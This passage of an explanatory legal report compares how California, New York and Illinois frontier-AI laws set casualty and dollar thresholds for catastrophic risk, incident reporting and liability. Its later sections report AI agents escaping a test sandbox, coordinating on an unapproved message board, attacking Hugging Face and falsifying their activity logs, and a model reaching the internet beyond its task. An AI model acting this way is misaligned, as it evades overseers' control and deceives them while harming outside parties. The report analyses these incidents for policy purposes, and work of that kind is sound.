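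The committee gave one reason for the high threshold, writing in its July analysis that with more than 100 casualties or more than $1 billion in losses, the bill would capture "only the most dire situations". This explains why the figures are large, but not why the casualty figure was 100 rather than 50, 200 or 1,000. The sentence does not appear in the September analysis, when the figure was 50.

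The committee also did not explain why it lowered the casualty threshold from 100 to 50. In July it discussed its other changes at some length, including the audits, a faster deadline for reporting imminent dangers, and the new revenue test for large developers, but it did not mention the casualty figure. The change appears only in the marked-up text, which follows a sentence about "clarifying, technical, and cleanup amendments". The summary still described catastrophic risks as those resulting in more than 100 deaths, which was wrong even for the unamended text, because serious injuries also counted.

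The committee gave some explanation for other numbers in the bill, but nothing comparable for the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion. It traced the revenue threshold of $100 million, later raised to $500 million, to a transparency proposal Anthropic had published a week before the hearing. It noted that the computing threshold matched the one in SB 1047 and was ten times the one in the EU AI Act. It also quoted the working group Newsom convened after his veto, which had discussed at length how to choose computing thresholds.

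The working group did influence the list of behaviours. It advised policymakers to concentrate on marginal risk, the danger that foundation models add beyond earlier technology such as search engines. The committee justified the listed behaviours on that basis, arguing that each would previously have required expert knowledge. But marginal risk cannot determine where to set a casualty threshold, because a model that makes a poison attack much easier adds danger whether the attack kills 40 people or 60.

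Opponents criticized the definition without proposing other figures. In a letter, the Chamber of Progress, a technology industry association, called it "vague and overreaching" and said it lacked clear and objective thresholds. The letter is weak evidence against the July text because it quotes the phrase "materially likely" and criticizes a $100 million computing-cost test, neither of which was in the bill by then.

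A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that listing a single incident alongside a "scheme, or course of conduct" was contradictory and greatly expanded the bill's scope. It wanted the definition to leave out blackmail, theft by deception, federal operations, public data, cyber threats and harms to which the model made no material contribution. By September the bill used only the single-incident test and had exclusions for public information, lawful federal activity and immaterial contributions. It still covered extortion, theft and cyberattacks, but only where no human meaningfully supervised the model. In its September letter the coalition thanked Wiener for the improvements and objected to other parts of the bill, such as its focus on large companies.

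Supporters did not defend the numbers either. Anthropic, which endorsed the bill in September, described the bill's subject as "a mass casualty incident or substantial monetary damages". The Secure AI Project and its allies wrote of "the most severe risks". Wiener did not mention the figures in his statements to the committee.

There appears to be no calculation on record for the figures of 50 people, 100 people, $500 million or $1 billion, including in the committee analyses, the letters printed with them and the veto message. The drafters may have chosen round numbers that sounded catastrophic and that nobody strongly opposed. Legislators often set thresholds this way, and a round number can still work well. But Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for its lack of empirical grounding, and the figures in the bill he signed a year later were no better grounded.

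If the original thresholds of $1 billion in damage and 100 casualties mark equally grave harms, they value each casualty at $10 million. That is roughly in line with official practice, since American federal agencies use a somewhat higher value for a statistical life when they weigh the cost of safety rules. Lowering the casualty threshold to 50 without changing the dollar figure raised the implied value to $20 million, even though the count includes people who are injured and survive. The increase could reflect a judgement that death and injury deserve more weight than lost property, or it could equally be a side effect of changing only one number. Nothing in the record shows that anyone compared the two figures.

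### New York, Illinois and other bills

New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with the higher casualty figure. The act's definition of critical harm did not require the harm to come from a single incident, but it had to involve either a weapon of mass destruction or a crime that a model committed without meaningful human intervention. In July, the California committee judged that the two bills defined their risks similarly and differed more in other areas, such as New York's 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and its penalties of up to $30 million.

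The March 2026 amendments replaced New York's definition with California's, including its casualty figure of 50. New York probably made the change because it wanted one set of rules for developers who would have to comply in both states. Governor Hochul had complained about a lack of specificity, but she can hardly have meant the casualty and dollar figures, which were already exact.

Replacing the definition made New York's law broader in some ways and narrower in others, much as the 2025 edits had done to SB 53. An incident with 51 to 99 casualties now qualifies, and the act no longer requires the harm to be a probable consequence of the developer's conduct. But it no longer adds together losses from separate incidents, and California's three exclusions now apply.

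Illinois adopted the same text in SB 315 in July 2026. A separate Illinois proposal, SB 3444, would limit developers' liability and uses the older term "critical harm". Michigan's HB 4668, a 2025 bill on safety protocols for large developers, used thresholds of 100 people and $1 billion, the figures then in the California and New York bills. Other states seem to have copied the lower figure of 50 people from California's enacted text, and the three enacted laws are the clearest evidence of that.

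Congress has not enacted a casualty or dollar threshold for frontier AI, but California's SB 53 allows for one. The act does not apply where federal law preempts it, and Cal OES, the state's emergency services office, may let developers meet the incident-reporting rules by following a federal standard that is at least as strict. If Congress chose different figures, the state definitions could lose much of their practical effect without being amended.

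### A yearly review that leaves out the figures

Section 22757.14 of SB 53, as reproduced by AGORA, limits the Department of Technology's yearly review to the definitions that determine who must comply. The department does not have to review the casualty and damage thresholds for a catastrophic risk.

The legislature repeatedly proposed ways to update the rules on who must comply, but none for updating the severity threshold. Inside Global Tech reports that SB 1047 would have let the state's Government Operations Agency adjust the computing threshold after January 1, 2027. The July 2025 version of SB 53 let the Attorney General redefine "large developer" by regulation. Business groups objected to that power, and by September the bill had replaced it with an advisory role for the department. The department now sends its recommendations to the legislature, which can ignore them.

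There is a case for letting a technical agency update computing thresholds while leaving casualty thresholds to the legislature. Computing thresholds go out of date as developers learn to get more ability from less computing power, and an agency can measure that. How many deaths amount to a catastrophe is a question of values, so better chips do not change the answer. Elected legislators are the right people to decide it, and they can amend the act at any time.

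That argument works better for the casualty figure than for the dollar figure, because the act does not index $1 billion to inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in 2035 will be worth about $744 million in 2025 dollars. The definition will therefore cover somewhat smaller losses each year without any new vote by legislators, while the casualty threshold stays the same. The effect is small compared with the uncertainty over business interruption, but it accumulates.

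The working group's advice also points toward a wider review. It urged policymakers to include ways to update particular values and to replace the metrics altogether if they stopped working. This advice concerned thresholds for deciding which models and companies to regulate, but experience could also show that a severity threshold was badly chosen. If several serious incidents each caused $300 million of damage, the legislature might want to reconsider the $1 billion threshold. The department could mention such incidents when it assesses evidence relevant to the act's purposes, though the act asks it for recommendations only on who is covered.

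Changing the figures would also take more than one edit. In the July draft, the whistleblower chapter of the Labor Code referred to the main definition, but the enacted version repeats it in full. If the legislature changed only the Business and Professions Code, the old figures would still apply to employees who report dangers. New York and Illinois would have to pass their own amendments to keep the three laws aligned.

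## Duties, penalties and immunities that depend on the definition

Under SB 53, a large developer can owe the state a penalty if it fails to publish a required document, makes a false statement that the act forbids, fails to report an incident or breaks its own safety framework. The deaths of more than 50 people caused by a model do not in themselves make its developer liable for a penalty under the act. Most of the required documents and forbidden statements concern catastrophic risk, so the casualty and dollar figures help determine what a company must study, publish and be truthful about.

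### The duties in SB 53

In the text that AGORA reproduces, a large developer must publish a frontier AI framework that covers ten subjects. Some, such as protecting unreleased model weights from theft, would be the same without a severity threshold. Four refer directly to catastrophic risk: how the developer decides whether a model's capabilities could pose it, how the developer reduces it, how outside experts check that work, and how the developer manages the risk from its own use of its models.

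On these four subjects the threshold limits what the developer must discuss. A company that has studied how its model might help someone poison 40 people can leave the study out. The act also sets no limit on how much catastrophic risk a company may accept, so a company that tolerates a good deal of risk meets the requirement if it describes its approach accurately. The company must then comply with its framework, and the Attorney General can sue it for breaking a published commitment. It can change its commitments without anyone's approval, but if it materially modifies the framework, it must publish the new version with a justification within 30 days.

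A transparency report is due when a company releases a new or substantially modified model. The figures affect this report only for large developers. Smaller developers have to give basic facts, such as the release date, supported languages, intended uses and a way to contact the company. Large developers must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk, the results, the involvement of outside evaluators and the other steps they took under their frameworks. They can include all of this in a system card, the technical document that many developers already publish with a model.

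A report at release does not cover models that a company uses only internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes a stage at which employees use models for practical work before outsiders get them, and mentions that the company held back one model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it needed more time to meet safety standards. Under SB 53, a large developer must also send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule that it chooses. These summaries are exempt from California's public records law.

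Because of the word "any", the provision requires a summary only of assessments that exist. The duty to carry them out has to come from the company's framework. The severity threshold also limits what officials receive. If a company concludes that an escaped internal model could do at most $300 million of damage and hurt nobody, it does not have to send them that assessment.

The ban on materially false statements applies to what a developer says about the catastrophic risk from its models and about how it manages that risk. A company would break the ban by announcing that its model cannot guide a novice through making a nerve agent when its tests show that it can, if an attack with the agent could foreseeably kill or seriously injure more than 50 people. Falsely denying that the model could carry out an unsupervised cyberattack would not break the ban if the losses could never come near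 $1 billion, although consumer-protection law might apply.

Large developers also may not make false statements about whether they have followed their framework, regardless of the size of any harm. For example, a company that claims to have run a promised test when it did not has made a false statement about its compliance, whatever the test was meant to find.

Both bans exempt statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so a sincere belief is not protected if a careful developer would not have held it. Developers have no dependable way to turn a test result into a probability of more than 50 casualties, so a company could often show that a low risk estimate was reasonable, even if a disaster later proved it wrong. It would have more trouble defending a public statement that left out a contrary result from its own tests.

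Whistleblower protection depends only partly on the casualty and damage figures. SB 53 protects safety employees who report either a danger from a catastrophic risk or a violation of the act. Those who report a violation do not need to show any danger, so an employee who reports that the company skipped a test required by its framework is protected even if the model turns out to be harmless.

Neither of these grounds covers a danger to 30 people if the company has not violated the act. An employee who reports such a danger would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which SB 53 leaves in place and which mainly protects reports of legal violations.

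Employees can also sue on their own behalf. If an employee shows that a protected report contributed to their dismissal, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A court can order the developer to pay a successful employee's legal fees. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and give monthly updates to anyone who reports through it.

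### Penalties, and what New York and Illinois changed

Under SB 53, penalties depend on the severity of the violation, up to $1 million per violation. For a company just above the $500 million revenue line, that maximum is 0.2% of a year's revenue. The act does not specify how to count violations, such as whether publishing a framework 60 days late is one violation or 60.

The penalty applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller frontier developer that lies about catastrophic risk breaks the act without facing the penalty. New York and Illinois copied this gap. Illinois requires all frontier developers to publish basic transparency reports and report incidents, but it penalises only the large ones, which may be why some law firms describe its act as a law for large developers.

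None of the three acts makes a catastrophe itself a violation. If a model contributed to 500 deaths but its developer had followed its framework, reported the incident on time and told the truth, the state could not collect a penalty under these acts. Victims could still sue under ordinary law, because all three acts leave existing rights and remedies in place.

| Point | SB 53 (California) | Amended RAISE Act (New York) | SB 315 (Illinois) |
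|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million for the first violation, $3 million for each later one | Same as New York |
| Framework | Describes how the developer "approaches" each subject | Describes "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject | Same wording as California, from January 1, 2028 |
| Summaries of risk from internal use | Every three months, or on a reasonable schedule the developer chooses | Every three months, or on a schedule the state accepts | Same as New York |
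| Disclosure statement before operating in the state | None | Renewed every two years | Renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year, from January 1, 2028 |

The disclosure statement is the closest thing to a licence in either New York or Illinois. A large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without filing one, and must also help pay for the state's supervision. But the statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, so a company can file one however dangerous its model is. The penalty for failing to file is $1,000 a day.

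New York's act also lets a new office in the Department of Financial Services write regulations and consider further reporting requirements. The office could ask for information about risks below the severity threshold if it decided that this would serve safety and transparency, though a developer might object that the act concerns catastrophic risk.

Illinois protects whistleblowers in much the same words as California, but without the rules on proof and legal fees. Its main addition is the audit. The auditor and the developer may not have a financial interest in each other, and the developer may not make payment depend on the result. The text enacted by the Illinois General Assembly lets the auditor see unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act. The auditor must report whether the developer has substantially complied, explain any material deviations and assess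 the developer's internal controls. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report.

The audit measures compliance with the company's framework and does not certify that a model is safe, so an auditor could find that a company had fully followed its framework and still think the framework was too lax. The audit may still help in interpreting the definition, because the auditor has to decide whether the company's assessments covered catastrophic risk as the act defines it. The auditor may therefore be the first outsider to examine how a company reads "more than 50 people" or "a single incident". If the company had counted deaths and ignored serious injuries, the auditor could record that as a deviation.

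Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* notes that Illinois will accept compliance with a federal regime in place of its own rules only if that regime also requires independent audits. California and New York set no such condition.

### From a level of harm to a level of capability

SB 53 leaves developers to write their own capability thresholds, the levels of model ability that signal a catastrophic risk. A developer cannot test directly whether a model would cause more than 50 casualties, so it has to reason backward from the harm. For a biological attack, it asks what an attacker would have to do, which steps a person with little training would fail at, and whether a model could get that person through them. That ability becomes the threshold. The developer then chooses tests that stand in for it, such as questions about failed laboratory experiments, and decides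 which safeguards to add if a model does well on them. The developer uses the casualty figure only at the start, to pick which attacks are bad enough to study.

METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, compares twelve developers' policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) and finds capability thresholds in nine. Most describe abilities in words, which Microsoft defends as more flexible while understanding of the risks is still developing. xAI and Magic rely more heavily on benchmark scores.

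OpenAI designates its *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, as its frontier AI framework under SB 53. The document covers severe harms, including those that involve more than 50 fatalities or $1 billion in property damage or losses from a single incident. SB 53 also counts serious injuries, so a chemical release that kills 10 people and seriously injures 60 meets the act's casualty threshold but not OpenAI's. OpenAI could still assess such a case, because the word "including" means that severe harms aren't limited to those above its thresholds.

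The framework sorts models into tiers without using casualty or dollar figures. A model reaches Tier 2 for chemical and biological weapons if it gives novices meaningfully more help in creating known threats than the tools available in 2021 did. It reaches Tier 3 if it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or if it can make a biological threat from start to finish without human intervention. OpenAI describes its tiers for harmful manipulation and for most loss-of-control risks as exploratory.

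The other document is OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, whose current version dates from April 2025 and which OpenAI still treats as the foundation of its safety policy. It defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Even at the low end, 2,000 casualties or $200 billion, these thresholds are 40 and 200 times those in SB 53. OpenAI says it set a high bar so that the worst risks get attention in proportion to their size, and that its safeguards also address many smaller harms.

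Yet the two documents describe the same capability thresholds for biological and chemical weapons. The Preparedness Framework's "High" level, as METR quotes it, matches Tier 2 almost word for word, and its "Critical" level matches Tier 3. OpenAI may have copied its existing thresholds into a legal document, which it could do because a capability test measures whether a novice can complete the steps. Whether the resulting attack would hurt 60 people or 6,000 depends largely on things the test does not measure, such as where the attacker releases the agent and how quickly doctors recognise it.

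OpenAI's most prominent use of a capability threshold so far also involved no casualty estimate. In *Path to Astra* (September 2026), OpenAI placed GPT-6 Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity, the first of its models to reach that level. The criterion was the ability to discover new vulnerabilities in many hardened systems and build working attacks on them, given suitable tools and access but no step-by-step human direction.

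OpenAI designates only its Frontier Governance Framework under SB 53, so breaking a promise made only in its Preparedness Framework would probably not count as failing to comply with its "own frontier AI framework". A false public statement about that promise could still violate the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk.

OpenAI loosened its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, when it dropped a rule against releasing models above "medium" risk. Fortune (2025) reported that the company would consider releasing a "critical risk" model if a rival had already released a similar one. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, reported in August that a rewrite was under way. The new version may replace the severity figures.

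Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, as quoted by METR, set one threshold at the ability to significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds obtain and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A higher threshold covered substantial help to the weapons programme of a moderately resourced state. Anthropic also changed its policy, replacing that version in February 2026 with version 3.0, a comprehensive rewrite. Semafor reported that month, in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate.

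Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. In version 3.0 of its Frontier Safety Framework, it identifies the main ways a model could cause severe harm and then the minimum capabilities each would require. A model reaches the first level for weapons if it helps attackers with low to medium resources enough to add expected harm "at severe scale". METR's excerpts give no number for "severe". SB 53 does not use expected harm, so a developer could reach different conclusions under Google's test and the act.

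Much like the legislators, Meta starts with bad outcomes, such as attackers with low or moderate skills obtaining known biological or chemical weapons of medium impact. It lists scenarios that could lead to each outcome and asks how far frontier AI would "uniquely enable" them. This test is harder to meet than SB 53's "materially contribute", because a model can make an attack much easier without being the only way to carry it out. Meta commits to stop developing a model that reaches the critical level if the company cannot reduce the risk.

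Some thresholds also cover dangers the act does not name. Automated AI research is among the most common concerns in the policies METR compared, but it is not one of the three behaviours in the definition. A company would have to argue that such research leads to one of them, for instance by producing a model that escapes control.

Under SB 53, two developers could test equally capable models, report opposite conclusions about whether they pose a catastrophic risk, and both comply. Unlike the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models, the act does not require capability thresholds to be measurable.

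### The deployment ban that New York dropped

Harm thresholds had a larger role in New York's original RAISE Act. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI safety and education act* (2025) prohibited a large developer from deploying a frontier model if that "would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm". Its thresholds for critical harm, 100 casualties or $1 billion, would therefore have helped determine whether a company could release its product.

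The ban covered more than public releases, because "deploy" included a company's own use of a model, except for training, development, evaluation or compliance with the law. The Attorney General could seek penalties of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The Attorney General could also ask for a court order, so a court could have ordered a company to withdraw a model.

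Suppose a developer found that its new model could help an unskilled group make a toxic gas. If no credible attack would have hurt more than 90 people or caused much property damage, the ban would not have applied, even if an attack was likely. If a credible attack could have hurt 120 people, the developer could have released the model only if the risk was reasonable.

The act did not define "unreasonable". A court might have borrowed the approach of negligence law and weighed the chance and size of the harm against the burden of avoiding it. If a human attacker intervened, the harm counted only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor, the attack was foreseeable as a probable consequence of those activities, and better design or security could have prevented or reduced the harm. A developer could have argued that chemical attacks are too rare to be a probable consequence of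 releasing a model.

The governor signed the act, including the ban, on December 19, 2025, according to the National Law Review's *New York's RAISE Act* (2026). It was due to take effect 90 days after becoming law, on March 19, 2026. The amendments she signed on March 27 postponed it to January 1, 2027. These dates imply that the ban was in force for about a week, though the governor and legislative leaders had already agreed to rewrite the act.

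The amending bill from the New York State Senate repealed the original article and replaced it with one that contains no ban. It also dropped the Attorney General's express power to seek a court order and cut the penalties to $1 million and $3 million. Under the new article, the developer of the toxic-gas model can release it if the company publishes a summary of its assessment and follows its own framework. The new article requires less of the developer but covers more risks, because it lowers the casualty threshold to more than 50. The company therefore has to assess the risk of an attack that could hurt 90 people as well as one that could hurt 120.

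A company's own framework can still bar it from releasing a model. In its Frontier Governance Framework, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk exceeds acceptable levels unless it adds enough mitigations. Releasing such a model would violate the duty to comply with the framework under SB 53 and the amended RAISE Act. But OpenAI decides what level of risk is acceptable, and it can revise the framework.

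The case for the original ban is that describing a danger accurately makes no one safer unless somebody acts on it. A company under commercial pressure could publish an alarming assessment and release the model the same day. The case for the amendment is that companies can tell whether they have published a document, whereas under the ban they would have had to guess how a court would judge a probability that scientists cannot yet measure. An exact casualty figure does not solve that problem, because the dispute would mostly have been about the chance of reaching it.

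### Immunity above the threshold: Illinois's SB 3444

An Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (SB 3444), would have protected developers from liability. As introduced, it said a developer that met certain conditions "shall not be held liable for critical harms." It defined critical harm much as the original RAISE Act did, with the same thresholds of 100 casualties and $1 billion.

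To qualify for the protection, the developer would have had to publish a safety protocol, follow it before releasing the model, and publish a transparency report at release. It would have lost the protection if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Recklessness generally means consciously ignoring a serious risk, so the bill would have protected a company that was merely careless.

Under the bill, a company with a similar protocol could also qualify for immunity by agreeing to follow the EU's safety requirements or by giving a federal agency access to its models for testing. Complying with another state's substantially similar law also counted. Large developers already had to publish frameworks and risk summaries under SB 53, so Illinois might have given them immunity in return for documents they were publishing anyway.

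Suppose a model helped attackers carry out a chemical attack. The developer had published everything required but carelessly failed to fix a known weakness in its filters. Assume a court would find it negligent under ordinary law, each victim's losses are $2 million, and property damage is small.

If the attack seriously injures 99 people, it does not reach the level of critical harm, so the immunity does not apply. All 99 can sue, and the developer owes $198 million, or $2 million per victim. If it seriously injures 100 people, the immunity applies, and the developer owes nothing even though the victims' losses total $200 million.

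This would have reversed the usual positions in a lawsuit. A developer has reason to argue under SB 53 that an incident harmed fewer people, but under SB 3444 its lawyers would have argued that the hundredth person's broken wrist was a serious injury. The other victims' lawyers would have argued that it was minor.

The bill also left out SB 53's condition that the harm come from a single incident, which could have enlarged the immunity. A developer could have argued that 60 victims of an attack in March and 40 victims of a separate attack in October totaled 100, and claimed immunity for both.

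Some laws limit liability for disasters. American law, for example, caps what nuclear operators owe after an accident, but it requires them to carry insurance and contribute to a shared fund that pays victims. SB 3444 created no such fund, so victims of harm above the threshold would have had to seek compensation from the attackers, who may have no money, or from public aid.

OpenAI backed the bill. *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) reports that a company spokesperson told Wired the approach reduced the risk of serious harm while still letting people and businesses use the technology. The strongest argument for immunity is probably that it rewards companies for publishing safety plans and protects them from being bankrupted by a lawsuit over someone else's attack. But ordinary law already lets a developer argue that it took reasonable care or that the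 attacker was to blame, so the immunity would have made a difference mainly where those defences failed.

Anthropic opposed SB 3444 and called it a "get-out-of-jail-free card against all liability". It supported another Illinois bill, SB 3261, which combined public safety plans and incident reports with rules on child safety. That bill would have made developers liable if their models caused a child's death, bodily injury or severe emotional distress, with no minimum number of victims.

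Two law professors also criticised SB 3444 in Munis's article. Anat Lior of Drexel University pointed out that liability for highly dangerous activities typically does not depend on the company's state of mind, and that intent would be very hard to prove in cases involving AI. Gabriel Weil of Touro University, who has worked with legislators on bills to increase developers' liability, called the approach "pretty indefensible" because companies would get near-total protection in return for meeting a very weak requirement.

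Experts told Munis in April 2026 that the bill was unlikely to pass, and it does not appear to have become law. SB 315, which the governor signed in July, contains no such immunity. It does not give private people a new right to sue, but it expressly preserves their existing rights and remedies, regardless of whether an incident injures 100 or more people.

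## Incident reporting and the Hugging Face breach

Most duties in the three acts apply before anything has gone wrong, but the duty to report a critical safety incident applies afterwards. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) told legislators that the breach did not count as a critical safety incident.

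### Four kinds of incident

California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident by the same closed list, in the same words. The names in the first column below shorten the phrases used in the acts.

| Kind | What has to happen | Harm required |
|---|---|---|
| Weight theft | Someone gains unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or copies them out | At least one death or bodily injury |
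| Catastrophic harm | A catastrophic risk materialises | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property losses, on the usual reading |
| Loss of control | A developer loses control of a frontier model | At least one death or bodily injury |
| Deception | A model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside an evaluation designed to elicit that behaviour | None, but the manner must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk" |

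One injury, even a minor one, is enough to make weight theft or loss of control reportable. Property damage doesn't count for these two kinds of incident. If an escaped model destroys $900 million of business records and hurts nobody, the developer has no loss-of-control incident to report, but it would have one if the model shut a warehouse door on a worker's finger and broke it. *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the duty as covering loss of control that leads to "injuries or damages". Under the act, dollar losses count only if they are large enough to make the event a catastrophic harm.

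Deliberate misuse can also go unreported. Suppose a poisoner gets expert help from a model that does exactly what its user asks, and 12 people die. Nobody has stolen the weights, and the model has neither escaped nor deceived its developer, so the developer would have to report the deaths only if they counted as a catastrophic harm. Twelve deaths are too few to meet that threshold.

A lawyer could challenge that last step because the act refers to "harm resulting from the materialization of a catastrophic risk" without giving a separate casualty figure. If the poison could easily have killed 200 people, perhaps the risk materialised when the attack took place, even though most of the likely victims survived. California's instruction to construe its act liberally would support this argument. The more natural reading is that a risk of more than 50 casualties materialises only when there are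 more than 50 casualties. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), an analysis from the Institute for Law and AI, adopts this reading.

### When the clocks start

| Law | Deadline | What starts it | Who receives the report |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California) | 15 days | Discovering the incident | Cal OES |
| Amended RAISE Act (New York) | 72 hours | Determining that an incident has occurred, or learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that one has | The new office in the Department of Financial Services |
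| SB 315 (Illinois) | 72 hours | Learning facts that establish a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred | The state's emergency management agency and the Attorney General |

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how many days it lasts. Route Fifty's *Hochul signs watered down AI regs* (2025) interprets California's wording as requiring a report only when an incident has definitely happened. Under that reading, a developer that suspects an incident could spend weeks investigating before its 15 days begin. In New York and Illinois, it could not wait until it was certain.

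New York's 72-hour deadline has two starting points, joined by "or", which leaves some doubt about when it begins. A company might have good reason to believe on Monday that an incident had occurred, reach a formal conclusion three weeks later, and count the 72 hours from then. A court would probably count from Monday, because the company's reading would make the words about reasonable belief pointless. The Illinois General Assembly avoided the problem by using only the reasonable-belief test.

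All three acts also have a 24-hour rule for emergencies. A developer that learns of an immediate danger of death or serious physical harm from a critical safety incident must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within a day. The rule applies only if a critical safety incident already exists. If a developer found its escaped model inside a hospital's drug-dispensing system before any patient was injured, there would be no loss-of-control incident yet, and the 24-hour duty would apply only if the model's behaviour met the test for deception. Once the model injured a patient, the developer would have 24 hours to warn an authority about the danger to others.

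Even when an incident must be reported, the report is short. In California it consists of the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, "a short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether the incident involved internal use of the model. Arnold and Llerena list questions that such a short report is unlikely to answer, including how hard the test environment was to escape, how long the company took to notice, and whether earlier incidents should have warned the company.

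According to CalMatters (2025), the public cannot obtain the reports through records requests, and the legislators and governor who receive them may get versions with trade secrets removed. Cal OES must publish only anonymised and aggregated information, in a yearly report to the legislature and the governor that is first due on January 1, 2027.

### The breach of July 2026

Hugging Face runs a public platform for sharing AI models and datasets. On July 16 it disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. Five days later OpenAI announced that the attack came from agents built on its models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model. OpenAI had been testing the models' hacking ability in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment, with the filters that normally block such work switched off. The agents got out, reached the internet and entered Hugging Face's systems,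 apparently without any human telling them to.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own. The attack lasted from July 11 to 13, and OpenAI connected it to its own testing only on July 20, according to the company's August 2026 *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

METR published its own findings on August 26, after investigating with OpenAI's permission. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged messages on an unapproved board, and about 700 of them joined the attack. The agents also falsified parts of their activity logs, according to Pho (2026), in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*, published by the San Francisco news site Mission Local.

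The investigation covered only the 18 days from June 26 to July 13, although OpenAI acknowledged detecting irregular activity in May. The investigators also agreed not to examine how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well it had responded. Their report therefore establishes much more about what the agents did than about what the company knew and when, although California's reporting deadline depends on what the company knew.

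### Applying the four kinds

Only SB 53 was in force in July 2026. Its reporting duty covers unreleased models, because it applies to any incident "pertaining to" a developer's frontier models, and the reporting form includes a question about internal use. The breach fell outside the act because it did not meet the act's harm requirement. The models' unreleased status was not the reason, although OpenAI later asked California to extend the act to models still in training or evaluation, as The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports.

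No public account of the breach describes a death or injury. Without one, the breach was not reportable as weight theft, even if a model's weights were stolen. It was probably a loss of control in the ordinary sense, since the agents left an environment OpenAI had built to hold them, but a loss of control is also reportable only if it involves a death or injury.

The agents in the breach carried out a cyberattack with no apparent human supervision and evaded their developer's control, so their behaviour fits two items on the closed list in the definition of catastrophic harm. But the damage was far too small to meet the definition. Arnold and Llerena describe the monetary harm as limited. KQED reported in July that it was unclear whether the attack had exposed customer or partner data, which would count as intangible property, but nobody appears to have suggested losses anywhere near $1 billion.

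That leaves deception, which requires an incident to meet all of several conditions. In July, Arnold and Llerena found each of them uncertain. The first is that the models used deceptive techniques against OpenAI. Arnold and Llerena wrote that the models had bypassed OpenAI's restrictions and tried to complete its test with stolen information, which looks like deception, but that they might simply have used every available means of solving the task. Public reports did not show whether the models had tried to hide what they were doing.

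METR's report largely settled that point a month later. An agent that falsifies its activity log gives its developer a false record, and people use the log to monitor the agent. The act refers to a model using deceptive techniques, which describes behaviour. A developer could still argue that "deceptive" implies an intention that software cannot have, but that argument seems weak, because the provision would then cover nothing.

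The act excludes deception in an evaluation designed to elicit "this behavior". KQED overstates this exclusion when it writes that the act "expressly excludes the kind of safety evaluation OpenAI was running". OpenAI's test was meant to elicit hacking in a controlled environment. Arnold and Llerena point out that, as far as they knew, OpenAI had not contemplated an attack on a real company, let alone designed the test to elicit one. The test was also apparently not meant to show whether agents would deceive their developer. The exclusion applies only to deception, so if an escaped model had injured someone during a test, OpenAI would have had to report the loss of control, whatever the test was for.

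An earlier case shows how the exclusion could apply. In April, according to KQED, an Anthropic researcher challenged an early version of the company's Mythos model to break out of an isolated system and send a message back. The model did so, then also found a way to reach the wider internet. The researcher had elicited the escape, so any deception in it would fall within the exclusion. The model's further steps are harder to classify because they arose from the task but were not part of it.

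The hardest condition to meet is the last, that the deception occur "in a manner that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk". The figures of 50 people and $1 billion therefore apply even to an incident that has hurt nobody. Arnold and Llerena argue that autonomous hacking ability makes an agent's actions more consequential, but so do most improvements in AI. They consider the breach "quite attenuated" from an event that could cause mass injury or destruction.

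The Hugging Face breach strengthens the case for reporting. Developers rely on monitoring to catch a dangerous agent early, but in this case hundreds of agents coordinated an attack on an outside company and falsified some of the records that could have revealed it. A similar attack on a payment network could plausibly cause more than $1 billion in losses. But a developer could argue that the comparison with a payment network is speculative, and that the sandbox and missing filters made the test unlike ordinary use.

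The act doesn't specify the baseline for the increase in risk. It could be the risk before the incident or the developer's latest estimate. Using the estimate would make more incidents reportable, since a surprising incident shows that the estimate was too low. Arnold and Llerena's doubt about this last condition still seems justified, but after August that condition was the only serious obstacle to treating the breach as reportable.

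If the breach was reportable, the deadline depended on when OpenAI discovered it. Fifteen days from July 20 ended on August 4, and OpenAI had described the event publicly by then. KQED reports that a spokesperson told Bloomberg the company had communicated with law enforcement and other authorities. The activity in May raises a more serious possibility. If OpenAI had recognised it as a critical safety incident before the month ended, its report would have been due by June 15, almost four weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. Too little is public about what OpenAI saw in May to decide whether the activity met the definition.

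### The hearing of August 10

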